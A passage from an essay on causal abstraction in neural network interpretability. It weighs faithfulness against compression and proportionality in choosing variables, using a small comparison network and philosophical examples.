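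They also require an explanation to be faithful, meaning that its intermediate values should closely match the model's activations at each layer. Faithfulness can conflict with compression. From "first item larger" we can work out that h1 and h2 are 1 and 0, whereas "different" leaves two possibilities, so the finer story matches the activations more closely. The coarser story is shorter because its rule for the answer has to cover only four combinations of values, while the finer story's rule has to cover nine. If the items run from 0 to 9 and the story records the exact differences, the rule has to cover 361.

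Williams and colleagues would choose the level of description according to the researcher's purpose. They point out that mechanisms can be nested. For example, one explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a single step, while another explains that step by the opening of the neuron's ion channels. They also note that controlling outputs, understanding how a model generalises and detecting deception may call for different ways of dividing up a network.

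Purpose can't settle everything, though, because some choices of detail make a story wrong. Exact abstraction requires every setting of a variable to have a definite result. Here are four possible variables for the first pair:

| Values of the variable | Does each value have a definite result? | Binary inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Same; different | Yes | 16 |
| Equal; first item larger; second item larger | Yes | 16 |
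| First item larger; anything else | No | 16 |
| First item larger; equal | Yes | 12 |

The variable "first item larger; anything else" is the network's version of "scarlet or not scarlet". "Anything else" includes both (0, 0) and (0, 1), which lead to opposite answers, so a story that uses this variable is incorrect, even though philosophers usually describe the fault as too much detail. The variable "first item larger; equal" corresponds to Franklin-Hall's "scarlet or cyan". Its predictions are correct for the inputs it covers, but it leaves out the four inputs whose first pair is (0, 1), and a researcher who uses it has to state that omission.

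Proportionality is partly a condition of correctness. If a variable gives the same value to states with different effects, the story does not meet the definition of abstraction, whether the variable's description sounds too general or too specific. If the only fault is that a variable gives different values to states with the same effect, the story is correct but more detailed than necessary.

Some evidence suggests that people care about this kind of economy. *Proportionality* cites experiments by Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng in 2000, which found that similar considerations strongly influenced people's causal judgments. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* suggests that people often prefer coarse generalisations such as "smoking causes lung cancer" to more detailed ones. This is a reason to use coarse variables in explanations meant for people, but it isn't evidence about what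 a network computes.

The choice is harder in trained networks, because two low-level states that realize the same high-level value rarely have exactly the same effects. A finer variable therefore usually predicts a little better but is a little harder to use. A researcher can measure the error of each story, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify how much extra error to accept for a simpler one.
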